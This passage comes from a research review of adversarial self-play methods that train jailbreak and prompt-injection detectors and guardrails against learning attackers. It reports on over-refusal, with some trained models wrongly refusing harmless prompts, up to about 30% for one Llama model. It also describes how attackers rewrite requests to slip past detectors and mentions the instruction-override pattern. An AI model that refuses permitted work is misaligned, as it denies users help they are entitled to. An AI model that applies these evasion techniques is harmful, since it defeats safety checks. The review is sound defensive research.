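They tested ABS on three sizes of Qwen2.5. On the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, ABS was clearly better than Self-RedTeam. WildJailbreak's disguised attacks succeeded 94.9% of the time on the original model, 88.5% after Self-RedTeam and 72.1% after ABS. ABS also preserved more of the model's reasoning ability, averaging 73.8% accuracy on five tests, compared with 67.1% for Self-RedTeam and 74.5% for the original. Results on the 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. On the 14-billion-parameter model, ABS did worse than Self-RedTeam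 on five of seven measures of harm, including WildJailbreak, where 70.6% of attacks succeeded after ABS and 66.1% after Self-RedTeam.

The evidence on harmless requests is unclear. For the 7-billion-parameter ABS model, the paper gives compliance rates of both 88.4% and 91.5% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Self-RedTeam's rate is 88.8%, so ABS is either slightly worse or somewhat better.

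The attackers differed more clearly. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded on 18% and 9% of 100 harmful requests against the original 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, while the ABS attackers succeeded on 35% and 24%. When the researchers matched each method's attacker with the other's defender, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes and the ABS attackers 17% and 18%. A weaker opposing defender could also explain the gap in these cross-matches, but the tests against the original models suggest that the ABS attackers were stronger.

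This gives some support to the self-consistency argument. But unlike Self-RedTeam, ABS both separates the roles and trains small adapters instead of the whole model. Using adapters could account for part of the gain on the smallest model, where full training damaged reasoning the most. Testing a version with one adapter shared by both roles would help show how much each change contributes. The question of whether to separate the roles rarely arises for detectors, because the attacker and the detector are usually separate models already.

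### Why the game need not be zero-sum

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, also drops the zero-sum reward.

AdvGame's judge looks at the quality of the answer. For a harmful request, it prefers a "deflection", which offers safe information on a related subject. For a harmless request, it prefers a direct and helpful answer. If the attacker earned a reward whenever the defender's answer was bad, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues think that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly trained. They reward the attacker for a specific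 mistake instead:

| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal if zero-sum | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Any poor deflection, including gibberish | Make the defender comply |
| Benign | Comply | Any unhelpful answer, including gibberish | Make the defender deflect |

The attacker now has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. When it rewrites a benign seed to provoke a deflection, it produces a benign decoy aimed at the defender's current weaknesses. A detector that outputs only two labels cannot answer with gibberish and can be wrong about a given prompt in only one way, so a zero-sum reward already gives its attacker the right goal.

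AdvGame's other change is to have the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. For each seed, the attacker writes two rewrites and the defender answers each twice. The judge picks the better answer to each rewrite, and the defender learns to prefer it. The judge then compares the two winning answers to decide which rewrite was the better attack, so an attack cannot win merely because the defender happened to give one bad reply. A rewrite that fails the intent check always loses to one that passes. If both fail, the choice is random.

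To learn from these choices, AdvGame assumes that each answer has a hidden score R and that the judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The training adjusts the model so that its preferences match the judge's, without calculating R. A penalty keeps both models close to their starting points, which helps the attacker keep writing readable text.

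AdvGame produced much lower ASRs than Self-RedTeam on most tests. On WildJailbreak's disguised attacks, Paulus and colleagues measured an ASR of 69.6% for the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 41.1% with Self-RedTeam and 8.5% with AdvGame. For Llama, the figures were 58.6%, 11.5% and 6.4%. General knowledge scores barely changed, and both models improved on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to difficult user requests.

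The effect on harmless requests was less favourable. Qwen's compliance on disguised harmless prompts fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. The paper describes compliance as "slightly decreased", but Llama wrongly refused about 30% of these prompts after training, up from about 1%. Its compliance on XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Llama therefore became much worse at recognising disguised harmless requests in particular, even though its attacker had been writing them throughout training. This shows that including decoys in the game does not guarantee a low false alarm rate.

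The improvement also depended on the kind of attack. Two automated attackers that write readable prompts succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8% of harmful goals against the original Qwen model, but on only 7.2% and 10.0% against AdvGame. An attack that uses the model's gradients to find unreadable strings succeeded on 25.3% against AdvGame, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only against readable attacks.

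### Which parts of the training matter?

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers are hard to compare. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam, the ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised attacks was 48.9% according to Self-RedTeam's developers, 41.1% according to Paulus and colleagues, 44.2% in *MAGIC* and 72.6% according to La Malfa and colleagues. These evaluations used different judges or settings, and possibly different versions of the trained model. Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and repeat the test, are more informative because the other conditions stay mostly the same.

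Most of AdvGame's gain in robustness did not require an attacker that learned to find better attacks. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training a version whose attacker learned only to follow the required format. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) was 69.6% for the original model, 16.6% for this version and 8.5% for the full system. On HarmBench, another collection of attacks, it was 5.1% for this version and 4.7% for the full system.

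Other parts of AdvGame mattered more. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the ASR on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%. The full system also generates training examples from a moving average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes. Without the averaging, the ASR was 49.5%. Anyone training a detector this way should probably check label quality and training stability before building a more elaborate attacker.

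Self-RedTeam's ablation compares self-play with training the same defender on a fixed set of prompts. With the extra fine-tuning in both cases, self-play lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised attacks by 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points for the three Qwen models and the standard Llama model. On HarmBench attacks, two of the four models improved by up to 2 points and the other two did slightly worse. On DAN, a test built from jailbreaks that users had shared, all four did slightly worse with self-play. The training seeds come from WildJailbreak, so the gain was largest on the test that most resembled the training data. The comparison may also favour self-play, because the fixed prompts appear to have been plain requests. If so, part of the gain could come from training on disguised prompts of any kind, rather than from an attacker that adapts.

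*MAGIC*, which trains separate attacker and defender models in turn, reports a more complicated result. These are its figures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Version | ASR, disguised attacks | Compliance, disguised harmless prompts | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker without initial training on examples | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
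| Attacker trained on examples, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full system | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full system has the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions, but it refuses fewer harmless requests. The version with no attacker was trained on plainly worded harmful requests and no disguised attacks, yet it refused half of the disguised harmless prompts while answering almost everything in XSTest. It had apparently learned to treat an elaborate form as a sign of harm.

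It is hard to say which version is best, because the full system misses 7.1 percentage points more of the attacks than the frozen-attacker version but wrongly refuses 5.2 points fewer of the disguised harmless prompts. With detectors, researchers could set both thresholds to give the same FPR and see which had the higher TPR. A chat model has no such threshold, so a lower ASR may only mean that the model has become more cautious. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the full system reduced the ASR from 58.3% to 7.6% but also lowered compliance from 100% to 94.4% on disguised harmless prompts and from 93.6% to 88.8% on XSTest.

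Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, return to a single model in both roles but add a memory of past failures. Their system, Safety Self-Play, stores prompts that drew unsafe answers from the defender and goals for which the attacker failed to find a good attack. It then chooses which of them to practise again by calculating

priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1)),

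where n is the number of times the system has replayed the item, N is the number of items in that part of the memory and c is a constant. The first term favours items on which the model still does badly, and the second favours those it has seldom replayed. For example, with N = 100 and c = 0.5, an item with a reward of 0 that the system has replayed ten times gets a priority of about 1.32. An item with a reward of 0.4 that it has never replayed gets about 1.67 and goes first. Once the reward for an item reaches a set level, the system removes it.

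In Wang and colleagues' ablation on Qwen, removing replay raised the success rate of one automated attack from 2.4% to 5.5%. Keeping replay but dropping the priority formula raised it to 4.5%. However, removing an item from replay as soon as the model handles it well leaves no check on whether the model later forgets it. A detector's developers could keep a sample of the solved cases and test each new version on them.

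The same ablation seems to contradict the self-consistency critique. Without the shared model, the ASR of that attack on Qwen rose to 6.9%, and the ASR also rose for every other attack and model that Wang and colleagues tested. If sharing weights weakened the attacker as much as La Malfa and colleagues suggest, separating the roles should have lowered the ASR.

But this comparison measures only successful attacks, and Safety Self-Play uses only harmful seeds. Its judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the defender's reward is (5 − score) / 4, so a model that refused everything would earn the maximum. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of safe prompts. Four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2%, but there is no figure for the original model, so we can't tell how much over-refusal the training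 added. The shared model may resist more attacks because it recognises them better or just because it refuses more often.

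## Which detectors have been trained this way, and does self-play beat a fixed attack set?

Several groups have trained separate detectors against attackers that change during training, as Deng and colleagues did with DuoGuard. Three systems from 2026 provide more evidence on whether the method works, because their developers also trained versions with parts of the game removed. The three are an ordinary prompt detector, a detector from a population of detectors, and a guardrail for AI agents that learns written rules.

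A fair test of self-play compares the detector with one trained on the same number of attacks from a fixed collection. Comparing it only with the detector before training is not enough, because a detector trained on many new disguised attacks will probably beat one that wasn't, however the developers obtained the attacks. An intermediate arrangement uses an attacker that never learns but writes fresh attacks against each new version of the detector.

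### A detector trained against a growing pool of strategies

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard, an open detector with 8 billion parameters, for 20 rounds. Their attacker is a 7-billion-parameter language model that applies written strategies from a pool, which grew from 50 to 200. New strategies came from public sources, combining or altering existing strategies, and revising ones that had failed.

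The attacker also learns which strategy to try after another has failed. It keeps a table in which T(i, j) is the probability of choosing strategy j straight after strategy i, and it updates the entry after each attempt:

new T(i, j) = T(i, j) + 0.1 × [r + 0.5 × (largest entry in row j) − T(i, j)].

Here r is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The middle term gives strategy j some credit if it tends to lead to a good next step. The attacker then rescales row i so its probabilities add up to 1. With 200 equally likely strategies, each entry starts at 0.5%. One success raises an entry to about 9.5%, while one failure barely lowers it, so the attacker quickly returns to sequences that have worked against the current detector.

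The detector trains on the attacker's rewrites together with the original seeds, and each round uses 500 examples:

| | Disguised | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25 | 25 |
| Benign | 225 | 225 |

Over 20 rounds, that makes 10,000 examples, of which only 500 are disguised attacks. If the attacker had used all 200 strategies equally often, each would have appeared two or three times. This small amount of training worked partly because Qwen3Guard was already a capable detector.

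The finished detector had an average TPR of 95.0% on nine collections of harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard had averaged 84.7%, and YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the other detectors that Qi and colleagues tested, averaged 89.0%. The finished detector also passed 97.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 94.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, so it did not reach its higher TPR by flagging everything.

The improvement over Qwen3Guard was uneven. On the S-Eval benchmark, the TPR rose from 52.0% to 90.0%, which accounts for about two fifths of the gain in the average. On the other eight collections, the average rose from 88.8% to 95.6%. Three of those eight had little room for improvement because Qwen3Guard already caught at least 98% of their prompts. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in public use, the TPR rose from 80.4% to 95.2%.

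### How much of that gain comes from self-play?

Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples. The first learned from a fixed dataset written by the final attacker, which had access to all 200 strategies. Two others faced an attacker that wrote new examples against the current detector, but its pool stayed at 100 strategies in one version and 200 in the other. In the last version, the pool still grew, but results against the current detector did not affect the pool or the choice of strategies.

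| Training attacks | Average TPR |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Written during training, fixed pool of 100 | 90.3% |
| Written during training, fixed pool of 200 | 92.5% |
| Written during training, growing pool, no feedback from the current detector | 91.7% |
| Full system | 95.0% |

The full system gained 10.3 percentage points over Qwen3Guard. Training on the fixed dataset accounted for 4.9 of those points (48%). Writing attacks during training with the same 200 strategies added 2.9 points (28%), and letting the attacker adapt added the last 2.5 (24%). The full system therefore beat training on the fixed dataset by 5.4 points.

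The difference looks larger when measured by missed attacks. The detector trained on the fixed dataset missed 10.4% of harmful prompts on average, and the full system missed 5.0%, so self-play cut misses roughly in half.

Fresh attacks help even if the attacker learns nothing, plausibly because a fixed dataset becomes easier as the detector learns it. Once the detector labels an example correctly with high confidence, the loss on that example is close to zero, and further training on it changes little. An attacker that writes during training can keep producing rewrites until the current detector gets one wrong.

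How much of the gain comes from fresh attacks and how much from adaptation depends on the control. The version with a growing pool but no feedback reached 91.7%. Adding feedback to it gained 3.3 points, which is 61% of the advantage over the fixed dataset, rather than the 46% found when the control is the version with a fixed pool of 200. The growing-pool version without feedback did slightly worse than the fixed-pool version, possibly because its pool was small in the early rounds, while the other had every strategy from the start.

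The fixed pool of 200 is also an imperfect control for adaptation. It comes from the complete run, in which the attacker revised its strategies using feedback from successive detectors. Both the "fixed" attacker and the fixed dataset therefore include those revisions. A developer who had never run the game would not have this pool, so the comparison may understate what an adaptive attacker contributes.

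Two other weaknesses could make self-play look better than it is. Qi and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so they did not measure how much results vary between training runs. A 2.5-point difference in an average over nine benchmarks could also come from a 22.5-point change on just one of them, and the S-Eval score changed by 38 points between Qwen3Guard and the finished detector.

The more serious weakness is that they report only the TPR of the control versions, so a version may have scored higher just by flagging more of everything. This is plausible because removing the disguised benign prompts from training also raised the TPR while making false alarms more common. Ruling it out would require comparing TPRs at the same FPR. Based on the existing numbers, fresh attacks probably help, but we can't reliably estimate how much.

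Qi and colleagues also saved the attacker and the detector at seven stages and tested every pairing on requests from HarmBench. Later detectors resisted earlier attackers better, so learning new attacks did not make the detector forget old ones. Later attackers did well against earlier detectors. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the detector saved when the pool held 50 strategies. The detector also improved on attack families that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training.

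### Populations of attackers and detectors

*Peer Pressure* describes Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), a method designed mainly for finding vulnerabilities in code and also tried on jailbreaks. It trains four attackers and four detectors, which share one frozen 7-billion-parameter language model but each have a small set of trainable weights of their own. Only one detector is used after training, so training several adds no compute when the detector is run.

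The attacker rewrites a harmful request. It gets no reward unless the target model, which stays frozen, gives an answer that a separate classifier labels harmful. If it does, the reward is one minus the detectors' average confidence in the correct label. For example, if four detectors give a successful jailbreak probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 of being harmful, their average is 0.6 and the attacker's reward is 0.4. The full formula also accounts for how well the detectors judge the target model's answer.

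Qi and colleagues use a different rule, counting a rewrite as successful if it keeps its intent and passes the detector. Under PRPO, the detector trains against attacks that work on one target model. This avoids spending effort on disguises so heavy that the target model cannot follow the request, but it also gives the attacker little incentive to develop disguises that would work only on other models.

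When every attacker fails on a request, they all receive zero reward and learn nothing. Before self-play began in the code experiments, the developers gave the attacker supervised training and required it to produce a working, exploitable patch on at least 25% of attempts.

PRPO's main innovation is how it scores attackers and detectors. Raw rewards are misleading because some requests are easier to disguise than others. Suppose two attackers earn 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy request, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. Compared with the overall average of 0.5, the worse attacker on the easy request looks good and the better attacker on the hard request looks bad. PRPO instead subtracts the other attacker's reward on the same request, against the same detectors. The scores become +0.1 and −0.1 on both requests, so training favours the better attacker each time.

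This comparison reduces noise only if the rewards of the two attackers tend to rise and fall together. If σ² is the variance of the rewards, ρ is the correlation between attackers on the same request and m is the number being compared, the variance of the resulting scores is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × m / (m − 1).

With two attackers, this variance is smaller than σ² only when the correlation ρ exceeds 0.5. In the code experiments, ρ was 0.60, so the variance fell by about a fifth.

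Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the weakest member of a population and replaces it with either a slightly altered copy of a strong member or a mixture of two survivors. Members get a ranking bonus for differing from the others, which discourages the population from settling on one trick.

The detector's reward includes a penalty for false alarms. Apart from a term for judging the target model's answers, it is

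(1 / share of the class) × [½ × (1 − (1 − p)²) − λ × (1 if false alarm, otherwise 0)],

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. If 30% of the training prompts are benign, dividing by the share of the class gives each benign prompt more than twice the weight of a harmful one, so the two classes count equally overall. The penalty λ rises while the FPR in training is above 10% and falls when it is below. A limit of 10% would be far too loose for most chat services, but the setting can be changed.

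The researchers placed the trained detector in front of a frozen 9-billion-parameter chat model and tested the two together on the 1,725 items of WildGuardTest, a public test set. The ASR here is the share of items whose prompt passes the detector and gets an answer from the chat model that a judge finds harmful. The last column gives refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

| Detector | ASR | Refusals on XSTest |
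|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard, as released | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one detector | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Populations, scored against the overall average | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Full PRPO | 4.6% | 3.8% |

With a second judge, Llama Guard 3, ASRs were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher, but their order was the same. Neither test judge was used in training, which matters because the detector might share the training judge's blind spots.

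Full PRPO cut the ASR by 4.6 points compared with supervised training. Self-play between one attacker and one detector accounted for only 1.0 of those points. Using populations added 2.3, and comparing each member with a peer on the same request added 1.3. The gain from peer comparison was barely statistically significant over 12 training runs (p = 0.041). The advantage of self-play in this experiment therefore came mostly from having several opponents and from how training assigned credit. Refusals on XSTest hardly changed between the trained versions, so the lower ASR does not seem to result from general caution, at least on prompts of that kind.

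The population may also have had an advantage that has little to do with the game, because the researchers deployed the detector with the best record among four, whereas a single pair produces only one. They checked this in the code experiments by training four detectors independently, and found that having four to choose from explained some but not all of the gain.

The jailbreak comparison also has no version trained against a fixed attacker, which would be the most direct test of whether adaptation matters. In the experiments on code, which do include one, training against a fixed attacker improved balanced accuracy on unfamiliar applications by 1.5 points over supervised training, while PRPO improved it by 5.5. This is stronger evidence that an adaptive attacker helps than the *DARWIN* controls provide, but a hidden flaw in a program and a disguised request are different enough that the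 same ratio may not hold for jailbreaks.

The PRPO detector and WildGuard had similar F1 scores, which combine precision and TPR, on WildGuardTest's prompts, yet the ASR was only about half as high with PRPO. The two detectors may miss similar numbers of harmful prompts, but the chat model may refuse more of the ones PRPO misses. This would fit PRPO's training, which rewarded the attacker only for attacks that worked on a target model. Alternatively, PRPO may catch more attacks but raise enough extra false alarms to leave F1 unchanged. The XSTest results show no sign of extra false alarms, but XSTest's prompts contain alarming words rather than elaborate disguises.

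### A guardrail that learns written rules

*FORK* applies the same idea to AI agents. Its guardrail is a language model that checks an agent's replies and each action the agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. A second language model analyzes the guardrail's mistakes and adds to a library of written rules on when to block an action and what to tell the agent afterwards, while the guardrail's weights stay fixed. The attacker has its own library and reads every explanation the guardrail gives.

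Each training case pairs a harmful goal with a benign one in the same simulated environment, with the same tools. For example, the user might want to raise a rent payment while the attacker wants to send the payment to another account. Both involve editing a scheduled payment, so a guardrail that blocked all such edits would also block the user's request.

The system keeps every past version of the attacker and the guardrail and chooses opponents by solving the game between them. It looks for the mixture of past attackers that does best when the guardrail responds as well as it can. In the toy game with disguises A and B, this rule would pick each disguise half the time, rather than whichever one the latest detector was weakest against.

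Training updated the attacker and the guardrail four times each. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the ASR (here, the share of harmful goals achieved in any of five attempts) fell from 51.0% before training to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and 32.7% after its second. The next two updates brought no improvement, and the developers deployed the version from the second. The attacker kept finding small weaknesses in each new guardrail. All these figures come from the 65 cases used for training, so they cannot show how well the guardrail handles new cases.

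For that, the developers ran a separate test on scenarios adapted from published benchmarks, with an attacker that reads the guardrail's messages and adapts. They used the same language model as the guardrail in each of these versions:

| Version | ASR | Benign tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, no learned rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained against the initial attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% |
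| Trained against the latest attacker only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Full system | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Training against an attacker that never learned lowered the ASR by 3.5 points, and the full system lowered it by another 4.7 points. Unlike the controls in *DARWIN*, these results include a measure of harm to legitimate users. The full system was better on that measure too, so its lower ASR did not come from blocking more legitimate work.

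Letting the attacker learn did little to help the guardrail resist attacks when the guardrail trained only against the attacker's latest version. The attack success rate (ASR) was 36.2%, about the same as with the attacker that never learned. This would be expected if the two sides were cycling through the same strategies, as in the toy game. The evidence is thin, however, because the developers trained each version of the guardrail only once. The guardrail also has a different task from a jailbreak detector, since it judges whether a user has authorised an action rather than whether a prompt seeks harmful help.

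### Why the attack success rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put these systems in order by their ASRs, with PRPO first at 4.6%. But the three papers measure different things:

- Qi and colleagues count a request as a success if any rewrite keeps its intent and passes the detector within 60 queries. When they attack a detector, no chat model has to answer.
- In *Peer Pressure*, the main test sends each prompt once, and the chat model must also answer harmfully. The percentage is taken over all items in WildGuardTest, which includes harmless prompts, so the rate for harmful prompts alone would be higher.
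- In *FORK*, the attacker has five attempts, and the harmful action must actually take effect in the simulated environment.

If a detector missed 5% of attacks, independently on each try, an attacker with 60 tries would get past it about 95% of the time. If the attacker had only one try, and the chat model gave harmful answers to 36% of the attacks that reached it, the attack success rate (ASR) with the same detector would be 1.8%.

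Real results can differ just as much. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of HarmBench's requests when Qi and colleagues submitted them as written. When their attacker could rewrite each request and use the detector's responses, it got past Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of the requests, after fewer than three queries on average. An ASR is therefore useful for comparing versions within one experiment, as in the tables above, but a ranking across papers would mostly reflect how strong each attack was and how each paper defined success.

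### Would a prompted model do as well without training?

All these methods are based on the assumption that a detector needs special training. The alternative is to ask a capable general-purpose language model whether a prompt is harmful.

One result from *FORK* supports this alternative. For an agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the ASR was 95.0% with no guardrail. It fell to 22.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the guardrail with written instructions, no learned rules and only a fixed refusal message. Adding everything learned through self-play lowered it only to 22.1%, so almost all the protection came from a capable model with good instructions. Self-play mainly helped that model obstruct users less, as the learned rules raised the share of benign tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 86.1%.

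Mariaccia and colleagues made a broader comparison in early 2025. They asked six general-purpose models to classify prompts as harmful or benign and compared them with five specialised systems. Their overall score is

¼ × TPR on plain requests + ¼ × TPR on jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − FPR on plain benign requests).

A system that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything, so scores only slightly above 0.5 are poor.

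| System | Type | Score | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 0.926 | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | General | 0.896 | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 0.851 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 0.839 | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | General | 0.825 | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 0.820 | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 0.810 | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.700 | 0.0% |
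| LangKit | Specialised | 0.665 | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 0.646 | 0.6% |

Every general model scored higher than every specialised system. The best specialised system, NeMo, was a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues call their finding "the bitter lesson of misuse detection", after the argument that general methods using more computation tend to beat specialised ones.

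The gap between the lowest-scoring general model and the best specialised system is tiny, though, and the test favours general models in two ways. Half of the score for catching harmful prompts comes from plainly worded requests, which some specialised systems were not built to catch. GPT-4 also did the first classification of the prompts in the dataset. People then checked the borderline and harmful ones, and the researchers kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4, but its initial classifications may still have influenced the labels.

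Another reason to use the models as detectors is that their answers often conflict with their own classifications. In the post that accompanies the paper, Mariaccia and colleagues report such conflicts on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large. The usual concern is that a model answers a request it would label harmful if asked. In such cases the model can already recognise the request as harmful, so a separate call that asks only for a classification can catch it. In a preliminary test of 100 prompts, a vote among three models caught 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model.

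The newer test by Waibl and colleagues only partly confirms the bitter lesson. On plainly worded harmful content, the best specialised detectors and the best general models both caught between 93% and 96%, with no significant difference and similarly low FPRs. On jailbreaks, the general models had a higher median TPR on three of four datasets and a lower median FPR. On prompt injection, the two best detectors were specialised. Within a family of general models, the more capable ones did not catch more harmful prompts, although newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms.

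These results don't show whether a prompted model would beat a detector trained by self-play. Qi and colleagues compared their detector only with other specialised ones, and the jailbreak experiments in *Peer Pressure* used WildGuard as the outside reference. The specialised systems in the 2025 test were existing products, and their weaknesses may come from poor training data that self-play could improve. Waibl and colleagues also left out jailbreaks that an algorithm refines against a particular model, so the prompted models that did well in their tests may do less well against an attacker that can keep trying.

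Cost could favour specialised detectors even if prompted models are more accurate. Specialised detectors ran about five times faster on content moderation, and on jailbreaks the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. To illustrate the trade-off, Waibl and colleagues compare a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a dollar per call with one that catches 90% at a tenth of a cent. A service could run the cheap detector on every prompt and send only suspicious ones to the expensive model. Attacks that the cheap detector missed would never reach the expensive model, so it might be worth using self-play to train the cheap detector.

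## How are benign decoys made, and why should they help?

A benign decoy is a training example that resembles an attack but is correctly labeled as benign. It should keep the detector from flagging prompts just because they look like attacks. Papers also call it an adversarial benign prompt or a hard negative. The word "decoy" has a different meaning here than elsewhere in computer security, where it usually means a trap, such as a honeypot (a fake server that attracts intruders so that defenders can watch them) or a false answer that a system gives to mislead an attacker.

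### The shortcut that decoys block

Suppose a training set has 1,000 disguised attacks and only 10 disguised harmless prompts. A detector that flags every disguised prompt, without using the request inside, is wrong on only about 1% of them. If 1,000 decoys are added, 1,010 of the 2,010 disguised prompts are harmless, so flagging them all is wrong about half the time. The detector can then only do better by using the request.

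Decoys increase how much a detector can reduce its training loss by using the request as well as the disguise. A detector that can tell only that a prompt is disguised does best by giving all such prompts the same probability of being harmful, equal to the share of them that are harmful. Its average cross-entropy is then about 0.06 when that share is 99% and 0.69 when decoys lower it to 50%. Using the request could bring the loss close to zero in both cases, so the possible gain is about twelve times as large with the decoys.

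The detector cannot use disguise to predict the label as long as the harmful share is the same among disguised and plain prompts, so an even split between harmful and benign prompts is not essential. In Qi and colleagues' training data, 10% of the disguised prompts and 10% of the plain ones are harmful. With too many decoys, the detector could learn the opposite shortcut and treat disguise as evidence that a prompt is benign. This could happen if half of the plain prompts were harmful but only 5% of the disguised ones.

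The shares of harmful and benign prompts also have to match within each type of disguise. If every attack were a role-play and every decoy imitated computer code, the detector could sort them perfectly by format, even if half of the disguised prompts were harmful overall. This is a good reason to run the same attacker on harmful and benign seeds, as Qi and colleagues do. A detector could also separate weapons questions from cooking questions by topic, without learning anything about intent. Qi and colleagues take their benign seeds from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse, which should make harmful and benign prompts harder to tell apart by topic.

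Detectors that classify answers can learn shortcuts from one-sided labels too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in one training set are labeled "unharmful", and that detectors trained on such data are sensitive to the wording of refusals.

### Four kinds of decoy

Decoys differ in which feature of an attack they share:

| Kind of decoy | Harmless example | Shortcut it blocks |
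|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" | Flagging certain words |
| Dangerous topic | "Why can't people smell carbon monoxide?" | Flagging certain subjects |
| Jailbreak form | A long role-play with strict rules that ends in a request for a bread recipe | Flagging elaborate framing |
| Written against the detector | A rewrite of a harmless request that the current detector flags | Whatever the detector currently gets wrong |

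The categories overlap, because an attacker may well use alarming words or a role-play to cause a false alarm. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) is the usual test for alarming words, and it also includes harmful prompts for comparison. Many of OR-Bench's prompts fit the dangerous topics category.

### Decoys built from alarming words

The most detailed work on alarming words concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that prompt injection detectors react to single words. For example, injected text often tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the open detector ProtectAIv2 flagged a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

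To measure the problem, Li and Liu looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. The resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 sentences. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged 99% of them. ProtectAIv2 flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word and 54% of those with three.

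Their own detector, InjecGuard (now called PIGuard), gets its decoys from its own mistakes:

1. Li and Liu train the detector in the ordinary way.
2. They feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a single token cannot be an injection, so any token that the detector flags reveals a bias.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes harmless sentences from random combinations of one to three flagged tokens, and a language model checks them for malicious content.
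4. Li and Liu add the sentences to the training data and train the detector again from scratch.

The results depended on the number of decoys generated:

| Decoys generated | FPR on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Li and Liu chose 1,000 decoys because that number gave the best average score over harmless prompts, attacks and NotInject. Going from 500 to 2,000 decoys cut false alarms on NotInject by about 70%, but raised the share of attacks missed from 19.4% to 28.9%. They also tried a general technique for removing shortcuts, without decoys. It reduced the false alarm rate on NotInject to 13.3%, but the detector missed 34.5% of attacks.

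In another experiment, they found that even a small amount of one-sided data can make a detector worse. Before making any decoys, they added 435 attacks in formats that were rare in their training data, such as tables and log files. These were well under 1% of the training examples. The detector caught more attacks, but it also flagged more harmless sentences with trigger words, raising the FPR on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

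The improvement on NotInject probably overstates how much the decoys help in general. GPT-4o-mini generated both the test sentences and the training decoys from the same instructions, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. On a separate set of difficult harmless prompts, the decoys reduced the false positive rate only from 12.1% to 8.9%, although there was less room for improvement.

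Li and Liu found that retraining from scratch worked much better than fine-tuning the existing detector with the decoys, which lowered the FPR on NotInject only to 31.9%. A shortcut may be harder to remove from a detector than to prevent, which would be a concern for self-play systems that keep updating one detector. However, those systems give the detector new decoys over many rounds rather than once.

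### Harmless requests in jailbreak form

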